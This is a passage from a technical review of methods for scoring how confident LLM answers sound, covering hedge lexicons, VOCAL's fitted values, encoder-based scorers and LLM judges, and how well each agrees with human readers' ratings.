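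A hedge may express the doubt of someone other than the writer. "The curator said it was probably Rouen, but the register says Paris" scores 0.68, which reflects the curator's doubt about Rouen, even though the writer goes on to contradict the curator.

Finally, a writer can be quite sure that something is unknown. "The sitter's identity is uncertain" scores 0.36 because it contains the word "uncertain". "Nobody can say who the sitter was" makes the same point but contains no listed phrase, so the scorer treats it as a plain statement. "I don't know where Manet was born" scores 0.43, whereas other researchers have given refusals a fixed score of either 1.0 or 0.

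None of these problems affects a short answer that makes one claim with one listed hedge. For such answers, a lexicon takes little compute, gives the same result every time and lets anyone check where a score came from. Annotations of scope and source, like those in the older hedge corpora, could prevent some of the other errors, but a program needs more than a word list to work out scope and source.

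### VOCAL: fitting words to correct answers

Duan and colleagues also tested whether their lexicon could separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The lexicon did better than guessing in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the score was 0.41 because wrong answers tended to sound more confident than right ones.

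A lexicon that perfectly recorded how people understand "likely" would still do poorly on this test if a model used the word equally often in right and wrong answers.

VOCAL, the method that Duan and colleagues propose, replaces the readers' values with values fitted to the model's results. It starts from a set of answers already marked right or wrong and chooses the marker values that minimise this loss:

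loss = average of [−z log c̄ − (1 − z) log(1 − c̄)] + γ Σ Wᵢⱼ (cᵢ − cⱼ)²

Here cᵢ is the value of marker i, c̄ is the average value of the markers in an answer, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. The first part of the loss penalises high values in wrong answers and low values in right ones. The second part pulls the values of similar markers together, where W measures how similar two markers are and γ, set to 0.005, controls the strength of the pull.

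If each answer contains only one marker, and we ignore the second part, the best value for a marker is the share of answers containing it that are right. Suppose "probably" appears in 40 answers, of which 34 are right. Its loss is proportional to −34 log c − 6 log(1 − c), which is smallest when 34/c = 6/(1 − c), so c = 34/40 = 0.85. If the model had got only 10 of the 40 right, "probably" would have a value of 0.25. VOCAL therefore measures how often the model is right when it uses a word, regardless of how sure the word sounds to people.

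The fitted values predict correctness better than the readers' values. On GSM8K, they raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.41 to about 0.6. Duan and colleagues also compared VOCAL with two methods that use the probabilities a model computes while writing a single answer. VOCAL scored higher in five of six comparisons. Its biggest lead was on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, where it scored 0.717 against 0.568 when tested on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Values fitted to one model's SciQ answers gave scores of 0.60 to 0.72 when applied to other models' answers.

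The individual values are much less convincing. The table compares some of them with the readers' values. A dash means no value is listed.

| Marker | Readers | GPT-4o, SciQ | GPT-3.5, SciQ | GPT-3.5, MedQA (medical exam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 | 0.880 | – |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 | – | – |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 | – | 0.997 |
| not certain | 0.400 | – | 0.960 | – |
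| not completely confident | – | – | 0.760 | 0.003 |

Duan and colleagues interpret such gaps as differences in what people and models mean by the words. But a value of zero for "likely" more plausibly reflects a few wrong answers than GPT-4o using "likely" to mean "impossible". Eight of GPT-4o's markers, including "very likely" and "because", share a value of exactly 0.355, which would be unlikely if each value were based on plenty of separate evidence.

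The fitting method can also produce extreme values when markers appear together, because only their average matters. If "I think" and "likely" always appear in the same answers, and half of those answers are right, values of 1 and 0 fit as well as 0.5 and 0.5. The similarity term is meant to stabilize the values of rare markers, but it compares sequences of three units, presumably letters, since most markers have fewer than three words. By that measure, "likely" closely resembles "unlikely" and has nothing in common with "probable".

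The researchers gave each model the list of markers, told it to work uncertainty expressions into its answers, and had it report which ones it had used. Some hedges may be there only because of that instruction. The reported phrases for GPT-3.5 on the medical exam included "choice" and "best course of action", which are common wording in exam questions and express no uncertainty.

### Marker internal confidence

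Liu and Cohan averaged intrinsic confidence for each marker, which gives a separate table for every model on every dataset. They call each average the marker internal confidence, and they treated the absence of a hedge as a marker too.

They tested how well the averages carry over to new questions by comparing each one with the model's intrinsic confidence in new sentences containing the marker. Across the 13 models, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 when the new questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different one. The table gives the results for six of the models. Rank consistency is the average Spearman correlation between the order of a model's markers on one dataset and their order on another.

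| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank consistency | Rank consistency without plain statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

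The errors grow on other datasets largely because the datasets differ in difficulty. When Qwen3-32B wrote "probably", its intrinsic confidence averaged 0.58 on SimpleQA, whose factual questions are deliberately hard, but 0.96 on SciQ. Even "possibly" averaged 0.86 on SciQ, above "probably" on SimpleQA. The subject of a question is therefore a better guide to the model's intrinsic confidence than the hedge it chooses.

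Including plain statements can make a model's ordering of hedges look more consistent than it is. Most models had high rank consistency, but for 11 of the 13 it fell when Liu and Cohan left out plain statements. Suppose a model's intrinsic confidence ranks three hedges in the order "probably", "likely", "possibly" on one dataset, and "possibly", "probably", "likely" on another. The rank correlation is −0.5. If plain statements come first on both datasets, including them raises the correlation to 0.4, although the order of the hedges is no more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fall from 0.86 to 0.39 therefore means that it separates hedged from unhedged sentences fairly reliably but does not keep a stable order among the hedges.

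Some of the reshuffling could be chance, because the averages are often close together. Six common hedges from Qwen3-32B all averaged between 0.86 and 0.99 on SciQ, with "presumably" slightly above "probably". The extraction of markers also picked up some words that do not express doubt, such as "often" in a GPT-5 example saying that colder oceans are often more hostile to algae, where it describes frequency.

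### Can one table serve readers and models?

One table cannot give both the probability a word conveys to readers and the model's confidence when it uses that word, because a model's words often sound more or less sure than the model is. On SciQ, "probably" conveys about 0.70 to readers, while Qwen3-32B's intrinsic confidence when it uses the word averages 0.96. A faithfulness test should report that gap of 0.26, since the word would leave a user less confident in the answer than the model is. If the evaluator scored "probably" at the model's own average of 0.96, the average gap would disappear. This would happen with any model, however misleading its wording, because the score would be calculated from the same confidence values it is compared with.

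Values fitted to a model are still useful for predicting its errors. A developer who filters out doubtful answers might reasonably prefer VOCAL's values to a survey's, after fitting VOCAL's on the same model and kind of question. But those values do not measure how users interpret "very likely".

A model's probabilities are not a safe substitute for readers' values either. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, assign probabilities to the 17 phrases in the Illinois survey. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from the human respondents on 11 phrases, and GPT-4 on 12. For "likely", GPT-4's median was 15 points away from the respondents' median.

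Research on people suggests another way to translate between vocabularies. Dhami and Wallsten found that people used very different sets of probability phrases, but that phrases at the same rank in two people's lists had similar meanings. One person's third-strongest phrase could therefore stand in for another's. An evaluator could likewise rank a model's hedges and match them by rank to a reader's. This would require the model to keep its hedges in a stable order from task to task, which most of the models Liu and Cohan tested did not do.

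## How do trained models score a whole sentence?

Scoring with a word list gives the wrong result for phrases such as "by no means certain" unless the list includes the whole phrase. Researchers can instead ask people to rate how confident whole sentences sound, and train a model to predict those ratings. The model can learn the effects of negation, word order and unlisted phrases if the rated sentences contain enough examples.

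### How an encoder learns a score

An encoder is a language model that converts a text into a fixed-length list of numbers instead of writing a continuation. Its earlier training on large amounts of text tends to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. To get a score, researchers add a regression output, a formula that combines the numbers into one:

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

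Here h is the list of numbers for the sentence, w contains a weight for each of them, and b is a constant. The function σ, known as the sigmoid, keeps the score between 0 and 1. Training then has four steps:

1. Compute the score of a rated sentence.
2. Subtract the human rating and square the difference.
3. Adjust w, b and the encoder's own weights slightly, in the direction that shrinks the squared difference.
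4. Repeat for all the training sentences, usually several times, and test the result on other sentences.

Suppose readers rated "It was probably Paris" at 0.70, and the list has only two numbers instead of the usual several hundred. If h = (0.8, −0.5), w = (1.5, −0.6) and b = −0.2, then w · h + b = 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.3, and the score is about 0.79. This is about 0.09 higher than the readers' rating, so the next adjustment would lower the score a little.

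This procedure does not define hedges for the model. The model will use any feature of the text that helps predict the ratings, which could include length or subject. It also produces a single number, so a sentence that makes two claims gets one score unless someone splits it first.

### Certainty in scientific findings

*Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) trained an encoder on sentences that report scientific findings, half from paper abstracts and half from US news stories. Annotators used a six-point scale to rate how certain each finding seemed. In a separate round, they labelled six aspects of each finding as absent, certain or uncertain.

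| Aspect | Example of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Number | "approximately 250 individuals" took part |
| Extent | a bridge is "mainly" made of agate |
| Probability | a medicine "could possibly" cure cancer |
| Framing | "we suspect" that A affects B |
| Condition | a cure will work if the medicine can be made shelf-stable |
| Suggestion | patients "probably need" more medicine |

Annotators rated sentences as much less certain overall when the sentences expressed doubt about probability or suggestions, but doubt about numbers or extent made little difference. For example, "approximately" barely changed how certain a finding seemed to them, though a word list may count it as a hedge.

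The data set is small, with usable sentence ratings for 1,551 findings and aspect labels for 1,760. Because hedges are scarce in scientific prose, Pei and Jurgens chose the first 1,000 findings so that half contained a hedge. Two or more people rated each of these. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67 for sentence ratings and averaged 0.57 for aspects. (Alpha corrects for chance, as kappa does, but also handles more than two annotators and ordered scales.) The other 1,200 findings got only one rating of each kind. Pei and Jurgens drew 200 of these at random to represent ordinary scientific sentences.

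The table shows how well four models predicted the sentence ratings. SciBERT is an encoder pretrained on scientific papers, and RoBERTa is a general-purpose encoder.

| Model | Correlation, full test set | Correlation, random findings only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, counts of each hedge word | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Linear model, all words, order ignored | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| SciBERT | 0.63 | 0.57 |

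Hedge counts failed on the random findings even though the number of hedges correlated moderately with certainty in the annotated data (0.55 in strength). Pei and Jurgens attribute the failure to how few of the random findings contain hedges. A sentence can also express doubt without using any hedge on their list, as in "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship." The encoders' correlations are modest, but no scorer could match the ratings of the random findings perfectly, because each rating comes from one person and reflects that person's quirks.

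SciBERT reached an average F1 of 0.66 on aspects. It did poorly on uncertain conditions, which were rare in the training data. Larger language models have since become available, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

The study also shows how a rough scorer can still be useful. It applied the best of five SciBERT runs to 6,586 findings that appeared in both an abstract and a news story, and found that the news versions scored lower for certainty. Earlier studies had suggested that journalists exaggerate certainty. Random scoring errors largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a consistent error would not. If SciBERT underrated the certainty of journalists' wording, the news versions could score lower even if readers found both versions equally certain.

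### Assertiveness in five kinds of text

Ghafouri and colleagues wanted a scorer that would work beyond science and news. They drew 800 texts in equal numbers from five sources, including Pei and Jurgens's data set. Three expert coders and eleven others rated the texts for assertiveness. Individual coders' correlations with the average rating ranged from 0.50 to 0.81, with a mean of 0.70. If the average rating included the coder's own ratings, these figures somewhat overstate the agreement.

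They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer the coders' instructions with a number, rather than adding a regression output to an encoder. The version trained on ratings rounded to one decimal place worked best. On randomly selected texts kept out of training, its squared error was less than half that of earlier methods, including the SciBERT scorer.

That test used the same five kinds of text as the training. For a harder one, Ghafouri and colleagues trained each model on four sources and tested it on the fifth. They report a standardised squared error, which puts models with different output scales on an equal footing, but they do not give the formula. A common version is:

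standardised error = mean squared error / variance of the human ratings

Suppose four texts have ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5, and their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is also 5. A program that predicts 5 for every text has a mean squared error of 5 and therefore a standardised error of 1. A program that is off by one point on every text has a standardised error of 0.2.

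| Model | Persuasive essays | Scientific findings | Fact-check explanations | Newspaper comments | Debate posts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBERT scorer, unchanged | 1.91 | 0.83 | 1.56 | 1.92 | 2.31 | 1.71 |
| SciBERT scorer, fine-tuned | 2.60 | 2.08 | 1.29 | 1.54 | 4.26 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 1.85 | 2.14 | 2.05 | 2.06 | 1.79 | 1.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 1.89 | 1.53 | 2.15 | 1.85 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
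| Llama 3.2 11B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.16 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, rounded ratings | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.08 |

The fine-tuned GPT-4o's average of 1.08 is slightly worse than predicting the new source's average rating for every text. Llama 11B, an open model that Ghafouri and colleagues added in 2025, does only 13% better than this baseline. The comparison is a little unfair, because a scorer trained on four sources has no information about the average rating in the fifth. Some of its error may come from scoring everything too high or too low, even if it orders the texts reasonably well.

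The researchers may instead have standardised both sets of numbers, by subtracting each set's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The error would then equal 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation. Always answering the mean would still score 1, but so would a scorer with a correlation of 0.5, and a score of 2 would mean no correlation. This would make the average correlation about 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for Llama 11B. The 1B model's errors, all near 2, fit this reading well, but the 4.26 does not, because the formula cannot exceed 4. Under either formula, a scorer that halves the error on familiar kinds of text is unreliable on unfamiliar kinds.

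The unchanged SciBERT scorer also does worse on text from other sources. Its error is 0.83 on findings from its own data set, some of which were probably in its training data, and at least 1.56 everywhere else. Fine-tuning it on the other four sources raised its error on scientific findings to 2.08. Fine-tuning improved GPT-4o only modestly, and the prompted version had the lowest error of any model on debate posts. Each column covers only about 160 texts, though, so small differences may be due to chance.

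Newer models can score these texts fairly well without fine-tuning. When Gani and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate 759 of them, its mean squared error was 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical miss of about 0.2. The correlation of 0.63 is higher than the estimates above for unfamiliar sources, but it pools all five kinds of text. Some of that correlation could come from rating debate posts as more forceful than scientific findings, even if the model ranked the posts poorly against each other. The GPT-4o scorer had a similar Spearman correlation of 0.59 with the ratings that 467 survey participants gave to GPT-written explanations, which resemble one of the scorer's training sources.

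### A fast scorer for short answers

Tao and colleagues built their scorer for short answers to factual questions. They had four commercial models answer 200 questions at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to a refusal. They then paid crowd workers to rate how confident 10,000 of the resulting sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. They removed ratings far from the norm for the intended level and used the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings as the test set.

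Their "mapper" is DistilRoBERTa, a small encoder, with the regression output described above. They trained one version on human ratings of sentences that had too few remaining ratings for the test set. They trained the other without human ratings, labeling each sentence with the confidence level the writing model had been told to express: 0 for a refusal, then 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

They compared both versions against OpenAI models prompted as judges. With the "direct" prompt, the judge scores the sentence from 0 to 100 based on its tone. With the "decisiveness" prompt, from Yona and colleagues, the judge applies their probability definition to each claim in the answer. The typical error below is the root mean squared error. Cost and time are for scoring one model's answers to SimpleQA.

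| Scorer | Mean squared error | Typical error, points | Cost | Time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper, human ratings | 50.68 | 7.1 | near $0 | 1.32 |
| Mapper, intended levels | 85.19 | 9.2 | near $0 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5, direct | 183.23 | 13.5 | $0.53 | 678 |
| GPT-5-mini, direct | 191.92 | 13.9 | $0.11 | 578 |
| GPT-5, decisiveness | 278.39 | 16.7 | $3.12 | 638 |
| GPT-5-nano, direct | 300.36 | 17.3 | $0.02 | 663 |
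| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 351.64 | 18.8 | $0.05 | 654 |
| GPT-5-mini, decisiveness | 385.40 | 19.6 | $0.67 | 551 |

The mapper's typical error is about half that of the best judge. The mapper also runs on a local machine in just over a second, while the judges take 9 to 11 minutes. A bill of $3 hardly matters for a single evaluation, but it adds up if a developer scores answers continually while training a model, which is one of the uses Tao and colleagues suggest.

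However, the accuracy comparison gives the mapper an advantage. Its training and test sentences were separate, but in the human-rated version both sets came from the same four models answering the same 200 questions, and the same pool of workers rated them. The judges were given none of these workers' ratings, because the direct prompt has no examples and the few scored examples in the decisiveness prompt come from Yona and colleagues. The mapper's test resembles the easier of Ghafouri and colleagues' two tests, and the result could be quite different for a paragraph of medical advice.

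The judges also had different instructions from the raters. The raters had to give 0 to each of the 11 refusals in the test set, but a judge that followed the decisiveness prompt would give them the maximum score, missing by about 100 points each time. Over the 1,622 test sentences, those misses alone would add about 68 (11 × 10,000 / 1,622) to the judge's mean squared error, which is a quarter of GPT-5's total with this prompt.

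The test set is also lopsided, with 988 sentences at the moderate level and only 64 at the high level, which makes the errors hard to judge on their own. If the human ratings for the five levels were exactly 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, a program that gave every sentence 65 would have a mean squared error of about 326, lower than two of the judges in the table. This is only a rough benchmark, because the real ratings will differ from these round numbers. It suggests that the mapper, with a standardised error of around 0.16, has learned a good deal more than the average rating, and that some of the judges' scores were of little use without adjustment.

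A judge can rank sentences correctly even if its scores are too high or too low. Yeh and colleagues, who include several of the mapper's developers, later replaced the mapper with three small open models as judges. The prompt included human ratings of common hedges, and the judges' combined scores correlated at 0.85 with the crowd workers' ratings.

### Why the scores are not interchangeable

Each scorer imitates the answers that a particular group of people gave to a particular question.

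| Scorer | Texts it learned from | What the raters judged | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and Jurgens | single findings from abstracts and news | how certain the finding seems | six points |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | essays, comments, posts, explanations and findings | how strongly and confidently the text presents its arguments | 0 to 10 |
| Tao and colleagues, human ratings | short answers written at a requested confidence level | how confident the answer sounds | 0 to 100 |

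Rescaling all three scores to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. The sentence "More research is needed to establish whether the drug works" expresses doubt about the drug, so it should score low for the certainty of the finding, but it is worded firmly and could score high for assertiveness. The mapper was trained on no sentences of this kind, so its score would be a guess.

The mapper comes closest to measuring how sure an answer sounds, but its scores are not the probabilities that readers would infer. The workers' instructions included sample ratings of 60 for a sentence with "I believe" and 30 for one with "It might have been", which likely influenced the ratings they gave. Other sources give similar wording higher values. Kent put "we believe" at about 75%, and Duan and colleagues' lexicon puts "may" at about 50%.

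The version trained on intended levels has a different bias. One of the generated sentences, "I think he was probably 20", is listed under low confidence, which is labeled 0.5, but respondents in the Illinois survey gave "probably" a median of 70%.

An evaluator who needs probabilities could collect readers' estimates for a sample of the answers under study, then fit a curve that converts the scorer's output to the readers' scale. This would correct scores that are consistently too high or too low, but it would not help if the scorer ranked the sentences differently from the readers, as an assertiveness scorer might when an answer firmly denies a claim.

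## How does an LLM judge score confidence, and does it agree with people?

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that scores a text by following a prompt, so it requires no training on rated sentences. The prompt contains a description of the scale, a few scored examples and an instruction to return a number. Rewording the prompt can change what the judge measures, so researchers need to compare the scores from each new prompt with human readers' ratings.

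### From answer to score

Suppose a model writes, "Manet was a French painter. I think he was born in Paris, but I'm not sure." The usual procedure has three steps:

1. The judge extracts the claims and drops the hedges, which gives "Manet was a French painter" and "Manet was born in Paris".
2. It compares the original wording of each claim with example hedges that already have scores.
3. It returns a number from 0 to 1 for each claim, perhaps 1.0 for the profession and 0.6 for the birthplace.

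Yona and colleagues put all three steps into one prompt. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses one prompt to extract the claims and another to score the wording.

| | Yona and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini Ultra | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| What the scoring prompt shows | the question and the answer | a statement alone |
| What the score means | how likely the claim is to be true, judging only from the answer | how assertive the statement is |
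| Scored examples | four answers to one question | eleven statements on many subjects |

The four examples in the one-step prompt are all about the episode of the television series *Criminal Minds* in which a certain character becomes a profiler. An answer that begins "I think" scores 0.8, and an answer that names two possible episodes scores 0.5 for each. Yona and colleagues also tried asking the judge whether a statement was decisive and using the probability it gave to "yes" as the score, but this worked less well.

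The two-step version uses Ghafouri and colleagues' definition of assertiveness and adds rankings of common hedges and examples that range from the single word "supported" to an angry newspaper comment. The first prompt removes the hedges that the second has to score. If the second prompt included only "Manet was born in Paris", the judge would return a high score however doubtful the original answer was. The judge must therefore be given the original wording, but the scoring prompt has no place to specify which claim to score. The paper's main text describes a score for each claim, while its appendix describes one for each response.

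This makes no difference for an answer with one claim, but without extraction, the judge would have to give a single score to the plain statement and the doubtful one in the Manet answer above. Later studies with almost the same scoring prompt skip the extraction. Gani and colleagues score whole reasoning steps, and Liu and Cohan score whole sentences.

### Agreement on short answers

Yona and colleagues checked their judge on 100 model answers, which they rewrote to include hedges such as "highly likely". For each hedge, they compared the judge's average score with the middle half of the responses in the University of Illinois survey. They report that the scores generally agree with the survey responses, but they give no correlation. If they used all 17 survey phrases, each average is based on about six answers.

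Liu and colleagues repeated the test with 300 rewritten answers to PopQA questions and correlated the judge's scores with the survey averages. Gani and colleagues then ran a similar test with newer judges, which scored the texts one at a time or 20 per prompt.

| Prompt | Judge | Answers | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | Gemini Ultra | 100 | not reported |
| Yona and colleagues, tested by Liu and colleagues | not named | 300 | 0.210 |
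| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 300 | 0.665 |
| Gani and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one at a time | 300 | 0.872 |
| Gani and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20 at a time | 300 | 0.884 |
| Gani and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one at a time | 300 | 0.436 |
| Gani and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 20 at a time | 300 | 0.827 |

The older, one-step prompt has a low correlation of 0.210, and its Spearman correlation, 0.063, is hard to tell from zero. The 0.210 figure probably describes that prompt on a different model from the ones Liu and colleagues considered as judges, because Gemini Ultra is not among the seven candidates they list.

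Negative hedges may also have lowered the correlation. Given "It is highly unlikely that Manet was born in Lyon", a judge that extracts its own claims could reasonably write "Manet was not born in Lyon" and score it 0.9. The test's reference score is about 0.1, because survey respondents rated the probability that "highly unlikely" conveys. Eight of the 17 survey phrases convey less than 50%. If a judge reversed all eight and matched the survey exactly on the rest, the correlation would be about −0.28. A judge that understood every sentence but reversed only some of the eight could easily end up near 0.2.

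The two-step prompt has a related problem with the test's answer key. Nobody rated the 300 rewritten sentences. Each was assigned the survey average for its hedge, regardless of how the sentence used it. One of the prompt's own examples reads "We doubt anyone knows for certain" who wrote the film *Two*, but "it may have been" Rob Reiner. Its target is 0.224, the survey average for "we doubt". But the doubt is about whether anyone knows, and "may have been" suggests the odds that Reiner wrote it are closer to even. The example about the film *Mata* has the same problem, because it gives the low score for "little chance" to a sentence that firmly names the director. If the test contains many sentences like these, a judge that interprets them correctly will score lower.

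Liu and Cohan used the same judge and prompt to score 1,760 sentences, 110 for each of 16 survey phrases. The judge's average for every phrase was within 0.08 of the survey median, which seems too accurate for a judge with a correlation of only 0.665 in the earlier test. If the averages in that test were also right and the phrases were equally common, the individual scores would have to scatter around their phrase's average with a standard deviation of about 0.33. The largest standard deviation possible with those averages is 0.40, which would require every score to be exactly 0 or 1. The two sets of sentences probably differed in some important way, and awkward rewrites may be part of that difference.

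Scoring 20 texts in one prompt nearly doubled the correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Having "likely" in the same prompt as "almost certain" and "we doubt" probably helps a weak judge spread out its scores. But this also suggests that a sentence's score can depend on the other sentences in the batch. A batch in the short test could contain hedges from the whole range, while one in Gani and colleagues' main experiments would contain steps of written reasoning, which may all sound alike. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they chose for those experiments, gave similar scores whether it scored texts individually or in batches.

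### Agreement on longer texts

For longer texts, Liu and colleagues used 800 texts from Ghafouri and colleagues, which people had rated directly for assertiveness. The two-step set-up's scores had a correlation of 0.680 with those ratings. By this measure, the judge agreed with people about as well as a single coder did, since Ghafouri and colleagues' individual coders had an average correlation of 0.70 with the group's mean rating.

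Liu and Cohan later ran the same test with eight judges, choosing the best of three temperature settings for each (temperature controls how random a model's output is).

| Judge | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.680 | 0.663 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.649 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.639 | 0.620 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.617 | 0.475 |
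| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.599 | 0.544 |
| GPT-5 | 0.554 | 0.534 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.514 | 0.544 |

The oldest Gemini model ranks first and GPT-5 does worse than GPT-4o, but this doesn't mean that newer models understand hedges less well. Liu and colleagues had tested seven judges with several prompts and kept the combination that agreed best with people, partly on these same 800 texts. The prompt therefore suits Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score is the best of many attempts. Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same combination also agreed best with people on the short answers. Liu and Cohan tried other prompts for each model, which made little difference.

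Gani and colleagues' figure for long texts, 0.629, comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring 20 texts at a time. Their figures for scoring one text at a time match the Gemini 2.5 rows in the table to three decimals, so they don't independently confirm those rows.

Liu and colleagues also report an error of 0.635. Liu and Cohan describe this figure as standardised and compare it with about 0.72 for Ghafouri and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o. The 0.635 is almost exactly 2(1 − 0.680), which suggests that Liu and colleagues standardised both sets of scores. That would hide any tendency of a judge to score every text too high. Gani and colleagues report the error on the original scale from 0 to 1, where Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring texts in batches, was typically off by about 0.14 on short answers and 0.19 on long texts.

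### The answer key in the prompt

The two-step scoring prompt contains much of the answer key for the short test. It names 12 of the 17 survey phrases. Eight appear in ranked pairs, such as "almost certain" above "very good chance", and every pair is in the same order as the survey averages. The other four appear in scored examples: "little chance" (0.129), "we doubt" (0.224), "probably" (0.689) and "about even" (0.506). Rounded to two decimals, these scores match the averages that Gani and colleagues list for the same phrases in another prompt.

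The four example sentences also resemble those in the test. They all concern directors, screenwriters or birthplaces, which are among PopQA's subjects, so they may come from the same batch of rewritten answers. Gani and colleagues' prompt has the same examples and rankings, so their 0.884 has the same weakness. Yona and colleagues' prompt does not, because its examples use "I think" and "either … or", which the survey did not cover.

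Liu and Cohan's phrase averages allow a rough check of how much the overlap matters. If the judge were mainly copying from its prompt, it should do worse on survey phrases that the prompt leaves out. The table shows the average gap between the judge's scores and the survey medians, and between its scores and the survey averages. It omits "probable", which Liu and Cohan did not test.

| Survey phrases | Number | Gap from survey medians | Gap from survey averages |
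|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, with the survey's score | 4 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| In the prompt, without the survey's score | 7 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Not in the prompt | 5 | 0.014 | 0.036 |

The judge matches the averages best on the four phrases whose average scores appear in its prompt, but when it is compared with the medians, it does best on the phrases it was not shown. The differences are only a few hundredths, so most of its accuracy on these phrases does not depend on the overlap with the prompt. The judge also gave "likely" an average score of 0.71, even though one example, a scientific sentence containing the word, has a target of 0.267.

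Five phrases are too few to establish whether the judge, Gemini, agrees with people. Gemini's training data could also include the survey results, which have been on a public web page for years. One of the prompts that Liu and colleagues use to make models hedge more faithfully lists the survey phrases with their averages. The same 123 people's answers can therefore influence the model's wording, the judge's scores and the test of the judge.

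The four longer examples in the scoring prompt look like Ghafouri and colleagues' scientific findings, debate posts and newspaper comments. Even if all four come from the 800 test texts, they make up only 0.5% of the test set and would barely affect the correlation.

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence that models can interpret hedges without having seen the human ratings. The study collected its own human ratings of 14 phrases, and the two examples in its prompt used only "certain" and "impossible", which are not among the 14. The 94 participants and ten models read sentences of the form "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and gave the probability from the speaker's point of view, in steps of 5 from 0 to 100. They could not know whether Maria's boss had two pets, so they had to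 rely on the wording.

The researchers scored each response by the share of participants who had given the same number for that phrase. Always choosing the most popular number would score 27.6%. Individual people averaged 17.6%, Gemini Pro 25.4% and GPT-4 24.4%. Seven of the ten models agreed with participants more often than the average person did. OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B scored lowest, at 11.1% and 8.1%, and did not reliably give higher numbers to stronger phrases.

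### When the judge knows the answer

Belem and colleagues then replaced the unknowable statements with easy trivia. They wrote one true and one false statement for each of 30 questions, such as "The nearest planet to the sun is Mercury" and "The nearest planet to the sun is Mars." A new group of 89 people and the same ten models judged how sure the speaker was. The truth of the statement should make no difference, because a speaker who believes it is likely that Mars is the nearest planet is as sure as one who believes the same of Mercury.

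Across the six models that had agreed best with people, the average response was 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger gap than people showed. Agreement with the original human readings fell by an average of 4.3 points for the models and by 0.9 points for people.

The gap depended heavily on the phrase. Belem and colleagues report a difference of 49.5 points for "possible", compared with an average of 5.7 for "uncertain". If the figure for "possible" is an average over the six models, that one word accounts for about half of the overall gap. This is plausible, since "possible" gives little indication of how likely something is and leaves the most room for a model's own opinion.

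Two further checks gave the same result. On 400 statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models gave higher numbers to true statements, by 5.9 to 17.3 points. When the researchers used the models' probabilities for each number instead of only the most likely number, the gaps on the trivia statements were 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for GPT-3.5.

Belem and colleagues ran their experiments from April to June 2024. The models they tested are several generations old, so a current judge may not have the same 7-point gap. Newer models may be better at separating a speaker's view from their own, but they can also answer more questions, which gives them more opportunities to confuse the two.

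A gap of this kind would make the model under evaluation look better than it is. Suppose the model answers "It was probably Paris" to a question about one painter and is right, and "It was probably Lyon" to a question about another and is wrong. Readers who know nothing about either painter would give both answers 0.70. A judge with a gap of 0.07 might give them 0.735 and 0.665. Over many such answers, the model would appear from its scores to sound surer when it is right, although it used the same word every time.

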